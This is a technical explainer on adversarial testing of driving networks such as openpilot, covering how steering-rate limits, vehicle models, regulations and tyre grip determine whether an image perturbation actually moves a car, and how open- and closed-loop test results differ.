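# Limiting adversarial driving tests to what the vehicle can physically do

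## How a camera image becomes a steering movement

An adversarial test of a self-driving car changes the car's surroundings or its camera image to make the car fail. For example, the tester may print a pattern on a billboard or a patch of road, or send another vehicle along an awkward path. The change is called a perturbation, and the tester normally computes it rather than guessing. Researchers run these tests because the neural networks that process camera images sometimes produce badly wrong outputs for images that look harmless to a person. The network's output passes through software and machinery that limit how far and how fast the wheels turn, so a test that leaves out that software and machinery can report failures that no real car could produce.

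*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from openpilot, comma.ai's open-source system for keeping a car centred in its lane. In the example, a perturbation in a single camera frame makes openpilot command 90° of steering. Openpilot processes a new frame every 50 milliseconds, and in that time its software can change the steering angle only five times, by at most 0.25° each time. When the next frame arrives, the steering has turned by 1.25°, and a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) has moved sideways by at most 0.3 mm. If that frame is clean, the steering command returns to normal.

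### From the frame to the wheels

Sato and colleagues studied openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. That version cropped each camera frame to the road ahead and fed the network an image of 512 by 256 pixels, together with 512 numbers kept from the previous frame as memory. The network returned the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted driving path, each as 192 points one metre apart. The software fitted a smooth curve to each of the three and combined the curves into one desired path, using an average weighted by confidence.

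A lateral controller then turned the path into a steering angle. Openpilot used model predictive control, an optimisation that starts from the car's current speed and steering angle and searches for the steering that follows the path most closely within the vehicle's constraints. Actuation software broke the resulting steering command into small steps and sent them over the car's internal data network to the power steering. The wheels turned and the car moved, so the camera took its next picture from a slightly different place.

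The network and controller in this chain ran 20 times a second, and the actuation software ran 100 times a second. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual arrangement in robots, where each component runs at its own rate on the latest data it has. One bad network output therefore affects only a few actuation steps before a new output replaces it. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) cites this overwriting and the cap on steering changes as the reasons one wrong output rarely produces a lasting deviation.

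A large steering command can be reduced at several stages. The controller may reject a path that the car cannot follow. The actuation software caps each change of angle. Sato and colleagues call this typical of production systems, partly because the mechanism can turn only so fast and partly for stability. Most cars that run openpilot take a torque command instead of an angle, so the cap applies to torque. *commaSteeringControl* (2023), a dataset of about 12,500 hours of driving, lists the torque command both before and after its rate limit. On many cars, according to the dataset's notes, the power-steering unit smooths the command again. On cars that accept an angle, the largest permitted angle can change with speed, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*.

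The software version determines which of these filters exist. The 2025 release *openpilot 0.10* removed model predictive control, and the network now learns to produce a feasible trajectory from the car's current state. The limits further down the chain remain, so an analysis of the 2019 system still describes the actuator well, but no longer the controller.

### What the network puts out

Some driving networks output a steering angle directly. Von Stein and colleagues tested one such network, a re-implementation of Nvidia's DAVE-2, which maps a camera image to a single steering value. A tester can read the error from that value.

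Lane-detection networks make the job harder because the steering angle comes from the controller rather than the network, and many of the controller's calculations have no usable derivative with respect to the image. Sato and colleagues avoided this problem by computing perturbations that bend the desired path, reasoning that a controller built to follow the path will steer accordingly.

Most current research systems output a planned path. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call trajectories the dominant interface in the field, since a controller can track them and a safety check can compare them with the drivable area before the car acts. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, outputs a trajectory along with a written reasoning trace. Guan and colleagues also warn that the choice of controller can hide weaknesses in the network, so a test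 result reflects both the network and the controller. The controller can soften errors, but *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) notes that paths which disagree from one moment to the next can destabilise the control input. A perturbation might therefore do harm by making successive paths inconsistent, even if none of them is extreme.

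An attack's effect also depends on whether the car uses the output being attacked. Openpilot 0.11 still predicts lane lines, but only to draw them on the driver's screen, so an attack that bends them would distort the display without necessarily changing the steering.

### Perturbations and the search for them

Unlike random noise, an adversarial perturbation is fitted to a particular network. If img is the camera image and η (eta) the perturbation, the network receives img + η. In a purely digital test η may alter any pixel, while a physical test confines it to a real surface, which the car sees from a changing distance and angle. Sato and colleagues use only grey stains on a road patch, keep the stains darker than the lane markings, and leave the markings intact. Von Stein and colleagues use a roadside billboard divided into a grid, which is five cells by five at its coarsest. "Perturbation"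 can also mean a computed change to another vehicle's path, in which case η alters positions or accelerations instead of pixels.

Gradient-based search is the standard way to find η. Training a network means calculating how its error changes with each internal weight and adjusting the weights. The search for a perturbation leaves the weights alone and calculates how a chosen loss L changes with each element of η. The loss might be the squared difference between the network's steering output and a target such as full left. One step of the search is

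η ← P( η − α ∇L(η) )

where ∇L is the gradient, α the step size and P a projection, which replaces a candidate that breaks a constraint with the nearest one that satisfies it. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 and a step produces 1.2, the projection returns 1. Von Stein and colleagues run 400 such steps. Sato and colleagues compute gradients for a whole sequence of frames, average them, update the patch and then project it back into the set of plausible road stains.

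### Commanded and actuated steering

The steering angle that the network or controller commands and the angle that the car reaches need separate symbols. Von Stein and colleagues write

ψ_t = actuate(ψ̂_t | s_t)

Here ψ̂_t is the commanded steering at time step t, ψ_t is the actuated steering, and s_t is the state of the vehicle, which includes its position, heading and current steering angle. The vertical bar means "given". Under openpilot's limit, a car commanded to steer 10° left reaches that angle in two control steps if it is already steering 9.5° left, but needs 80 steps, or 0.8 seconds, if it is steering 10° right.

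In its simplest form the function is a clamp:

ψ_t = ψ_{t−1} + clip(ψ̂_t − ψ_{t−1}, −r, r)

The steering-rate limit r is the largest change possible or allowed in one time step, and clip replaces any value outside the range from −r to r with the nearer endpoint. A further clamp keeps ψ_t within the steering's maximum angle. The steering is in saturation when a command exceeds a limit and the car carries out only the limit value. With r at 0.25°, commands of 2° and 90° have the same effect if the steering starts at zero and a new command arrives 50 milliseconds later.

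Real steering also lags. *State-Space Modelling and Analysis* (2026) combines the lag with a clamp:

dψ/dt = clip( (ψ̂ − ψ)/τ, −s_M, s_M )

where τ is the time constant of the steering controller and s_M the maximum steering velocity. Take s_M as 25° per second, which is openpilot's limit in other units, and τ as 0.1 seconds for illustration. A gap of 90° would call for 900° per second, and the steering delivers 25. Saturation ends only when the gap has fallen to 2.5°, after which the steering eases towards the command.

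A first-order lag of this kind is still a simplification. It did not fit the test vehicle in *Drifting in the Future* (2026), a paper on automated drifting, because the steering overshot when commands changed quickly. The measured angle trailed the command by 140 milliseconds on average, almost three openpilot frames. This delay was measured on one vehicle in violent manoeuvres, and other cars will have different delays. Since version 0.10, openpilot has estimated the delay for each car while driving and used that estimate to steer.

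Confusing the steering-wheel angle with the road-wheel angle can throw a calculation off by a factor of ten or more. The steering-wheel angle is how far the driver would turn the steering wheel, while the road-wheel angle is the angle of the front tyres to the car's body. The steering ratio is the first angle divided by the second. Openpilot's vehicle model, in *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model*, takes the steering-wheel angle as input and divides it by this ratio before calculating how sharply the car turns. With a ratio of 15, turning the steering wheel by 1.25° turns the tyres by about 0.08°. Anyone who uses a published steering limit has to find out which angle it refers to. DeepManeuver uses neither angle and gives its steering values on a scale from −1 to 1.

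### From steering angle to position

To predict where the car goes, most of this research uses the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one steerable wheel and the two rear wheels into one fixed wheel, and it assumes that neither slips sideways. With x and y for the position of the rear axle's midpoint, θ for the heading, v for the speed, δ for the road-wheel angle and L for the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), the equations are

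dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = (v / L) tan δ

A car with a 2.7 m wheelbase, driving at 20 m/s with its front wheels turned 1°, follows a circle of 155 m radius and turns by about 7.4° per second.

Many authors track the centre of gravity instead. The car's body then points in a slightly different direction from its motion, and *The Hybrid Extended Bicycle* (2023) gives the equations with that extra angle β:

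dx/dt = v cos(θ + β)

dy/dt = v sin(θ + β)

dθ/dt = v tan δ cos β / (l_f + l_r)

β = arctan( l_r tan δ / (l_f + l_r) )

The lengths l_f and l_r run from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles and add up to L. *Nonholonomic dynamics and control of road vehicles* (2021) notes that the model contains neither mass nor moment of inertia. It needs so few parameters that a tester can take them from a specification sheet. In the form above, the wheels can jump instantly to any angle. The version on the CommonRoad-Control documentation page *Kinematic Bicycle Model* prevents this by making δ part of the vehicle's state and its rate of change a bounded input, which enforces the steering-rate limit.

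The assumption that tyres do not slip is accurate at low speed and becomes less so as speed rises. Openpilot's code uses the kinematic equations only below 0.1 m/s and switches to a model that includes tyre stiffness above that. For most cars, the stiffness model gives a gentler turn at the same steering angle as speed increases. The kinematic model therefore tends to overstate how sharply a car turns, so an upper limit on the car's movement based on it is more likely to be too high than too low.

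A car's reachable set is the set of all states it can get to from its present state within a given time, under its limits. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) defines it by applying the model to every permitted starting state and every permitted input, then taking the union over all moments up to the time horizon. If the car with the 2.7 m wheelbase drives at 10 m/s for one second, with any steady road-wheel angle between 2° left and 2° right, its possible end points form a shallow arc just under 10 m ahead, reaching 0.65 m to each side. If the wheels have to start straight and can turn by only 2° per second, the arc shrinks to about 0.22 m on each side. In both cases, no perturbation can put the car a metre to the left at the end of that second, whatever the network outputs.

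For most realistic models nobody can compute the exact set, so engineers compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains it. In the example with the steady angles, a rectangle 10 m long and 1.3 m wide would work, although it includes points that the car cannot reach, such as one 10 cm ahead and half a metre to the side. If the rectangle misses an obstacle, the rear axle's midpoint misses it too, but an overlap doesn't show whether the midpoint can reach the obstacle. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) finds that the excess can become a problem over long horizons, and that the size of the time step helps control it.

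### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The kind of test determines whether any of these limits affect the result. An open-loop test runs the network on recorded inputs, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it as a test in which the model's actions do not affect future states. In a closed-loop test, the real or simulated vehicle acts on the network's output, which changes what its camera records next. The perturbation from the opening case would score as a steering error of about 90° in an open-loop test, but as a fraction of a millimetre in a closed-loop test.

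Studies have tested attacks both on recorded images and in closed loop. *AD²* (2026) lists one study that perturbed each image of a recorded dataset separately and reported the change in steering angle. It lists another that ran in closed loop, without traffic, but reported only steering angle. *AD²* itself tests attacks in closed loop with traffic and counts infractions.

Open-loop tests persist because they are easy to run and exactly repeatable. They can overstate an attack's effect by counting a huge command that the actuator would have cut down, or understate it by missing small errors that add up over many frames. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for ordinary driving, without attacks. Across seven systems, the distance between predicted and recorded paths had a rank correlation of only −0.36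 with the closed-loop driving score, where a perfect predictor would reach −1. The system with the smallest path error, UniAD, came second to last in closed loop. Seven systems are too few to rule out a real relationship (p = 0.43). An open-loop score that ignores the distance between paths and instead rates outcomes such as collisions, departures from the drivable area and progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. An open-loop score can therefore be informative if it measures consequences for the vehicle, which steering error at the network's output does not.

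## Why a large error at the network's output may barely move the car

An adversarial test can measure the steering angle that the network commands, the path it plans, or how far the car ends up off course. These measurements can differ widely because the steering-rate limit reduces a huge error in the commanded steering, and commands from the next frames then replace it.

Together, these effects can make a perturbation with a larger average output error move the car less than one with a smaller average error. For example, consider two perturbations applied over ten frames, or half a second, to a car with openpilot's steering-rate limit, a 2.7 m wheelbase and a steering ratio of 15, driving at 20 m/s. One adds 60° to the steering-wheel command in the first frame only, for an average error of 6°. The other adds 3° in every frame, for an average error of 3°. Under the kinematic bicycle model,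 the first leaves the car about 5 mm off its path after half a second, while the second leaves it about 5 cm off. The rate limit lets the steering wheel turn only 1.25° in response to the 60° error before the next frame reverses it, whereas the wheel reaches the full 3° of the steady error in 0.12 seconds and stays there.

An error's duration matters so much because a steering angle changes the car's heading gradually, and the new heading then moves the car sideways. While the steering is turning at its maximum rate, the sideways distance grows with the cube of time. An error that lasts 20 frames therefore moves the car about 8,000 times as far as one that lasts a single frame.

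Overwriting a bad output protects the car only if the next outputs are correct. A billboard or a road patch stays in view for seconds and can corrupt every frame during that time. A network with memory can also carry an error forward. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested a steering network called Chauffeur, which computes each angle from the previous 100 images. At 20 frames a second, one bad image could influence its output for five seconds, though how strongly depends on the network.

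### Studies that measure the output alone

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) noted in *DeepBillboard* that the next frame may quickly correct a steering error, so they looked for one billboard image that would mislead a steering network in every frame as a car drives past. They first recorded video while driving past a plain board with marked corners, then computed a single image that made the total steering error across the recorded frames as large as possible. Because a change that increases the error in one frame can reduce it in another, they used each frame to alter only the pixels that affected it most. Finally, they pasted the image on a 6-by-4-foot board beside a straight campus road, drove past at 20 mph and ran the network on the new video.

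They did this in sunshine, in cloud and at dusk, with one image to pull the steering left and another to pull it right. The average steering error in the six tests ranged from 4.86° to 26.44°. The left-pulling image in sunshine produced 8.88°, well below the 23.34° expected from the first set of videos.

The researchers had no self-driving car, so a person drove the car straight down the road throughout. The camera therefore never saw the billboard from the positions where the wrong steering would have taken the car. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem a little by including videos from routes shifted left and right when they computed the image.

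To judge which errors were dangerous, they converted angle into distance:

d = v · i · sin(α′ − α)

Here v is the speed, i the time for which the error lasts, α the correct steering angle and α′ the misled one. At 20 mph, an error of 19.8° for a third of a second gives one metre, and 268 of the 900 frames exceeded that angle. But the formula is only correct if the whole car instantly points 19.8° away from its proper direction. Steering doesn't work that way, and the distance shrinks quickly under more realistic assumptions:

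| Assumption about the 19.8° error | Sideways distance after a third of a second |
|---|---|
| The car's direction of travel changes by 19.8° at once | 1 m |
| The front tyres turn by 19.8° at once | 0.6 m |
| The steering wheel turns by 19.8° at once, with a steering ratio of 15 | 4 cm |
| The steering wheel turns towards 19.8° at openpilot's maximum rate | 5 mm |

The last three rows use the kinematic bicycle model with a 2.7 m wheelbase. The Udacity driving data, one of the datasets in the study, record the angle of the steering wheel, so the second row is probably too high. Openpilot's limit is only one example, and a car with faster steering would move further than the last row shows.

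The billboard could still be dangerous. The car took about 3.4 seconds to cover the 100 feet before the board. If the steering error had stayed at 8.88° for all of that time and nothing had corrected the car's course, the car would have ended up 1.6 m off its path under the assumptions in the last row. But the error grew as the board filled more of the image, so the largest errors had the least time to move the car. The recorded drives cannot show how far a car would have moved, and DeepManeuver later re-tested the method in closed loop.

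An error in a predicted lane line affects the car's motion even less directly. In *Finding Property Violations through Network Falsification*, Von Stein and Elbaum (2022) searched for small image changes that make openpilot's driving network break a stated safety rule, a technique known as falsification. One of their three rules forbids a small image change from shifting the last point of either nearby lane line by more than 0.925 m, a quarter of a lane's width. In their main example, a slightly grainy version of a road image moved the last point of the right line 1.118 m to the right. The left line moved 0.302 m the same way, so the straight road seemed to bend gently. Random noise of the same strength barely changed the network's output in the images they checked.

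The search ran ten times on each of ten images. It broke the lane-line rule in 47% of runs, a rule about the network's confidence in its lane lines in 17%, and a rule about the network's confidence in the positions of cars ahead in 58%.

The 1.118 m error measures how far the predicted lane line shifted, not how far a car would move, because the test included neither a controller nor a vehicle. The shift is also at the far end of the line, and a moving car would receive many new predictions before getting there. However, von Stein and Elbaum held the network's memory constant, so they could not observe whether an error would persist into later frames. They showed that the network's prediction is fragile, but their suggestion that such a violation could cause a lane departure remains a hypothesis.

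### How far recent attacks close the loop

Some recent work still measures only the network's outputs. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), whose method first appeared in a journal in 2024, computes one faint pattern and adds it to every frame of a recorded drive. The pattern is meant to steer the car to the right and speed it up at the same time. The paper tests three driving networks on 14 clips of 15 to 66 images each. On simulated clips, the mean steering and speed errors were 29.2° and 22.3 km/h for one network, and 25.6° and 19.6 km/h for another. On real clips, they were 3.54° and 11.0 km/h for the third.

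These averages count errors in the wrong direction as negative, so a pattern that made the steering swing from side to side would rightly score close to zero, because its effects on the car would largely cancel. Zhang and colleagues also report that, for the most affected network, the steering error was above 3.5° in 96.3% of frames and above 28° in 45.4%. The 3.5° figure is more useful for a car with a tight steering-rate limit, since a larger command would hardly turn the wheels faster.

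The test does not limit these commands, however. Even at an acceleration of 1 g, which is more than most cars can manage, a speed change of 22 km/h takes 0.6 seconds. And since the clips are recordings, the car never drifts to the right, no matter how hard the network steers that way.

DeepManeuver is designed to push a moving car off its path in simulation. On the real clips, it produced a mean steering error of 0.61°, the lowest of the six methods that Zhang and colleagues compared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it was designed for simulators. The result is a fair comparison of output errors on recordings, but it doesn't show which method would move a car furthest.

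*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) closes more of the loop. Its attack, DERAIL, targets planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one. The sets tested range from 20 to 16,384 candidates. If two candidates have similar scores, a slight change in the image can make the planner switch from a safe path to a very different one. The attack changes each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. A second version pastes a computed patch onto the image of a nearby vehicle.

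They evaluated the chosen paths with NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. A simulated controller follows the path, a kinematic bicycle model computes the car's motion, and the benchmark checks for collisions and departures from the road. The share of scenes in which the car caused a collision rose as follows:

| Planner | Clean images | Pixel changes | Clean images, patch test | Patch |
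|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

These figures are a much more direct indication of harm than a steering error is, because a controller and a vehicle model turn the planner's path into simulated motion before the result is measured. Bouzidi and colleagues describe the evaluation as closed-loop, but it is only partly so, because the planner produces one path per scene and the simulated car follows it to the end without taking new pictures. The test therefore accounts for the car's limited ability to follow a plan but not for overwriting. A real planner would usually produce a new path before the car had completed much of the old one.

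Whether the new path would be any better depends on the perturbation. Bouzidi and colleagues also computed one fixed pattern to use on every frame. DiffusionDrive collided in 34.7% of scenes with this pattern, compared with 44.3% when they computed a new one for each frame. A fixed pattern could therefore spoil many plans in a row, and replacing each plan with the next would then offer little protection. But every scene in this test starts from a position on the recorded drive, so the result does not show what the planner would do once the car had begun to leave that path.

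Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a strong correlation for outcome-based open-loop scores, which is some reason to trust this type of measure. But the correlation comes from ordinary driving, where no attacker corrupts the later frames.

DERAIL's success rate is less trustworthy than its collision rate because Bouzidi and colleagues count any drop in the driving score from its value without an attack as a success. On one recorded drive, a patch of random colours reached 100% success against GTRS-Aug, although the collision rate stayed at 16.7%.

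### Small errors that become departures

Output measures can also miss danger. If the steering wheel were 1° off and nothing corrected it, a car with a steering ratio of 15 and a 2.7 m wheelbase, driving at 20 m/s, would be 1.5 m off its path after about 4.2 seconds. Openpilot's rate limit does not reduce this error, because it is smaller than the change allowed between two frames.

In closed loop, a good network steers the car back when it drifts off centre, so the error never builds up. But the drift may also produce views unlike those the network was trained on, and its errors may then grow. Neither effect appears in a recorded drive.

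Ul Haq and colleagues first measured the disagreement in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They generated 50 random scenarios in a commercial driving simulator and tested two steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in each one in two ways. In the open-loop test, the network received images from a drive along the planned road, and the researchers compared its steering with the correct angle. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car. The images had no adversarial perturbation, so all errors were the networks' own.

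An open-loop result was acceptable if the average steering error was below 2.5°, and a closed-loop result if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Acceptable in open loop only | 22 | 17 |
| Acceptable in closed loop only | 0 | 0 |
| Unacceptable in both tests | 24 | 24 |

Each network passed 26 scenarios in open loop. Autumn failed 22 of these in closed loop, and Chauffeur failed 17. In one scenario, the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane even though the steering error was below 1° in every image, so a stricter open-loop threshold of 1° would also have missed the failure.

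A single large output error may still barely move the car, even though the empty row shows that no scenario with a large error ended well, because the error in this study is an average over a whole drive. An average above 2.5° usually means that the network was wrong for a long time, not that it gave one extreme output among many good ones. The empty row is also weaker evidence in Autumn's case than in Chauffeur's. Autumn failed 46 of its 50 closed-loop tests, so the row would have been empty about 6% of the time even if the open-loop score had no relation to driving, compared with about 0.1% for Chauffeur.

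The high failure rates probably don't carry over to cars on the road, so the direction of the disagreement is more informative than its size. Both networks were trained on real footage, and the simulated scenarios included rain, snow and fog, while the real test footage was sunny.

The 2021 study added a third network, Komanda, and extended the work to more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Ul Haq and colleagues again found that large average errors always led to serious departures, but many departures involved only small errors. To save simulation time, they also looked for conditions, such as types of road or weather, in which the faster open-loop test would give the right answer. No condition they found predicted agreement between the two tests with a probability above 71%. A tester can therefore treat a large average error as a warning, but should not skip the closed-loop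 test because the error is small.

An adversarial test that searches for the largest steering error may miss some of the most effective perturbations. A small push that is always in the same direction produces a low average error, but the steering limits don't reduce it.

### Which measure supports which claim

A measure taken at the network's output can support a claim about the network. Claims about the car need more of the chain between the camera and the road:

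| Measure | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error or lane-line shift in one frame | A small image change can produce a wrong output | Whether the error lasts, and whether the car can follow it |
| Average error in one direction over consecutive frames | The perturbation pushes the output steadily one way on a recorded drive | What the network does once the car leaves the recorded path |
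| Collision or road departure when a vehicle model follows one plan | The plan is dangerous if the car carries it out | Whether later plans correct it |
| Lateral deviation, lane departure or collision in closed loop | The perturbation causes the failure under the simulated conditions | Whether the real car has the same limits, delays and camera view |

Even the closed-loop measures need a comparison run without the perturbation. Autumn strayed more than about a metre in 46 of 50 scenarios on clean images, so a tester who only counted departures would blame the perturbation for failures that happen without it. Lateral deviation avoids this problem because it measures the distance between the paths driven with and without the perturbation. But it doesn't show whether the deviation is dangerous, since half a metre may be harmless in a wide lane but cause a crash beside a parked lorry. To claim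 a safety failure, a tester therefore also needs the distance to the lane edge or the nearest obstacle.

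## Choosing the limits on steering, acceleration and grip

A simulated car needs limits on how it steers, brakes and accelerates. These can come from the steering mechanism, the control software, vehicle regulations or the grip of the tyres, and the values differ widely. For example, a common set of research parameters lets the wheels steer about 14 times as fast as openpilot's 2019 software did. The tester has to work out which limits would still apply in the situation being tested.

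### What the steering mechanism can do

A vehicle's hardware limits its steering angle and steering speed. Researchers who lack a manufacturer's figures often take these limits from CommonRoad, a public collection of test problems for motion planning. Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger (2017), in *CommonRoad*, provide vehicle models with bounds on steering angle, steering speed, driving speed and acceleration. They ask anyone who removes a bound to say so, because removing it makes a planning problem easier. In an adversarial test, removing a bound would make a failure easier to find.

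CommonRoad's parameters for a BMW 320i include a wheelbase of 2.578 m, a maximum road-wheel angle of 1.066 radians (61°) and a maximum steering speed of 0.4 radians per second (23° per second). With a steering ratio of 15, that speed is about 344° per second at the steering wheel, compared with 25° per second in openpilot's 2019 software.

Published parameters need a plausibility check. At a steering angle of 61°, the kinematic bicycle model gives a turning radius of 1.4 m at the rear axle, far too tight for a passenger car. A car of this length with an 11 m turning circle needs only about 32°. The error would distort a parking test but would hardly affect a test at 50 km/h, where the tyres lose grip long before the wheels reach either angle.

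### What the software permits

Openpilot's limits exist mainly so that the driver can intervene. According to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*, the car must not change its path so quickly that the driver can't react safely. The page cites two standards for its actuator limits, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. It states that, under the sideways limits, maximum actuation takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 m sideways. For a car that starts out straight, this requires a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s².

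The limits in the code vary from car to car. One version of openpilot for General Motors cars raises the steering torque to its maximum of 3 newton-metres in 30 steps of about 30 milliseconds, and can remove it in 20 steps. It limits forward acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 4 m/s². The steering angle that a given torque produces depends on speed and road surface, which change the forces on the tyres, so a tester has to measure how the car responds to torque. Comma.ai's page *Limitations* lists sharp curves among the places where openpilot may perform poorly, because the torque it can produce is limited.

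Where the system enforces a limit also matters. Comma.ai's post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes checks in the panda, the device that connects openpilot's computer to the car. These checks restrict the steering messages and do not depend on the neural network, so no camera image can loosen them. Comma.ai requires modified versions of openpilot to pass its full set of safety tests, but anyone can edit the code, so the tester should read the limits from the version installed in the car.

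### What regulations allow

Two United Nations regulations limit how hard an assistance system may steer by capping lateral (sideways) acceleration and lateral jerk, which is how quickly that acceleration changes. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including lane keeping. Regulation 171 covers systems that control both steering and speed while the driver supervises.

| | Regulation 79, 2018 text | Regulation 171, 2024 text | Regulation 171, 2025 text |
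|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral acceleration, cars and vans | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s², or 3.3 m/s² for up to 2 seconds |
| Lateral acceleration, buses and heavier lorries | 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s², or 2.8 m/s² for up to 2 seconds |
| Lateral jerk, averaged over half a second | 5 m/s³ | 5 m/s³ | 5 m/s³ |

The first column comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) text of Regulation 79 (2019), the second from UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), and the third from the revision in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025). Regulation 79 has changed since 2018. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a series of amendments from 2022 that added an automatic response when the driver stops reacting. It also reports that a further revision of Regulation 171 was still a draft in January 2026.

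Each manufacturer declares its own limit, which can be much lower than the 3 m/s² maximum. Under the 2018 text, manufacturers had to declare at least 0.8 m/s² for a car's lane-keeping system at speeds between 100 and 130 km/h, so two approved cars on the same motorway could have limits of 0.8 and 3 m/s². The 2025 text of Regulation 171 also allows some overshoot, so a car with a declared value of 2 m/s² may reach 2.3 m/s² at any time and 2.8 m/s² for up to two seconds. To predict how a particular model will behave, a tester needs its declared value.

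The jerk limit is easy to misapply because it is an average. An average of 5 m/s³ over half a second lets lateral acceleration change by 2.5 m/s², even if the whole change comes at once. A car that used this allowance fully could move 1 m sideways in about 0.88 seconds, close to openpilot's figure of 0.9. If a simulation caps jerk at 5 m/s³ at every instant, the same movement takes 1.1 seconds, so the simulated car can't move as quickly as the regulation allows. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2020 supplement to Regulation 79 specified a filter for lateral acceleration and a sampling rate of at least 100 Hz, so a tester who checks unfiltered simulator output for compliance may count brief spikes that an official test would smooth out.

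These values reflect policy as well as physics. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to document GRVA/2020/7* (2020) records an attempt to raise the limit for cars to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 60 km/h, falling to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h. The higher limit would have applied only when the temperature was above 4°C and there was no heavy rain. Regulation 171 kept the limit at 3 m/s² for every speed.

A movement within the legal limits can still cause a crash. A car on a straight road that accelerates sideways at 3.3 m/s² for two seconds moves 6.6 m, nearly the width of two lanes. The regulations rely on the driver to stop such a movement. Under Regulation 79, a driver must be able to overpower lane keeping with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. The 2025 text of Regulation 171 lets some systems stop prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. For those periods,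 manufacturers must normally assume that a driver takes at least one second to respond to an alert and take hold of the wheel.

Regulation 171 covers only systems that a driver supervises, so a test of a driverless car needs other figures. The lane-keeping limits in Regulation 79 apply only at 10 km/h and above, and they do not cover emergency steering, which the regulation treats as a separate function.

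### What the tyres can hold

Tyres can produce only so much force, and braking, accelerating and cornering all draw on it. Engineers describe this with the friction circle, also called Kamm's circle:

√( a_long² + a_lat² ) ≤ a_max

Here a_long is the acceleration along the car's direction of travel, a_lat is the lateral acceleration, and a_max is the maximum acceleration the tyres can provide. On a level road, a_max is about μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². *Vehicle Models* (Alrifaee, 2026) explains that the limit is close to a circle because tyres produce almost the same peak force lengthwise and sideways.

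If a_max is 8 m/s², a reasonable round figure for a dry road, a car braking at 6 m/s² has √(64 − 36), or about 5.3 m/s², left for cornering, and a car braking at the full 8 m/s² has none. If a simulation caps braking and cornering at 8 m/s² separately, a perturbation can combine the two for a total of 11.3 m/s². That is 41% more than the tyres can supply, and a search for the worst failure is likely to exploit the excess.

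Forward acceleration has a tighter limit because the engine's power is limited. Althoff and colleagues cap it at a_max up to a switching speed v_S and at a_max · v_S / v above it. Alrifaee gives 20 km/h as a typical value for v_S. With a_max at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s could accelerate at no more than 2.2 m/s² but still brake at 8 m/s².

Openpilot has used a similar rule with much lower values. In a version from April 2024, *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* caps total acceleration at 1.7 m/s² at 20 m/s, rising to 3.2 m/s² at 40 m/s. A car already cornering at 1.5 m/s² at 20 m/s may add only 0.8 m/s² of forward acceleration. The cap does not reflect the remaining grip, since grip does not double between 20 and 40 m/s.

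The value of a_max matters as much as the formula. CommonRoad's BMW has an a_max of 11.5 m/s², which requires a coefficient of friction of 1.17. Ordinary road tyres rarely reach that even on a dry road, and on ice a_max may be only about 1 m/s².

Even with the right a_max, the circle can allow more acceleration than the car can achieve. Althoff and colleagues simulated the BMW in a left-hand bend for one second, starting at 15 m/s. The kinematic bicycle model made the tightest turn, a model with tyre slip ran wider, and a detailed model with 29 state variables ran wider still. In the detailed model, the tyres began to lose their effect before the car reached the edge of the circle.

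### How speed changes which limit binds

In the kinematic bicycle model, a car's lateral acceleration is its speed times its rate of turn:

a_lat = v · dθ/dt = v² · tan(δ) / L

Doubling the speed quadruples the lateral acceleration for the same road-wheel angle δ. Solving for the angle gives δ = arctan(a_lat · L / v²). For a wheelbase of 2.7 m, the largest road-wheel angles are:

| Speed | Dry road (8 m/s²) | Regulation (3 m/s²) | Ice (1 m/s²) |
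|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 41° | 18° | 6.2° |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 12° | 4.6° | 1.5° |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 3.1° | 1.2° | 0.39° |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 1.4° | 0.52° | 0.17° |

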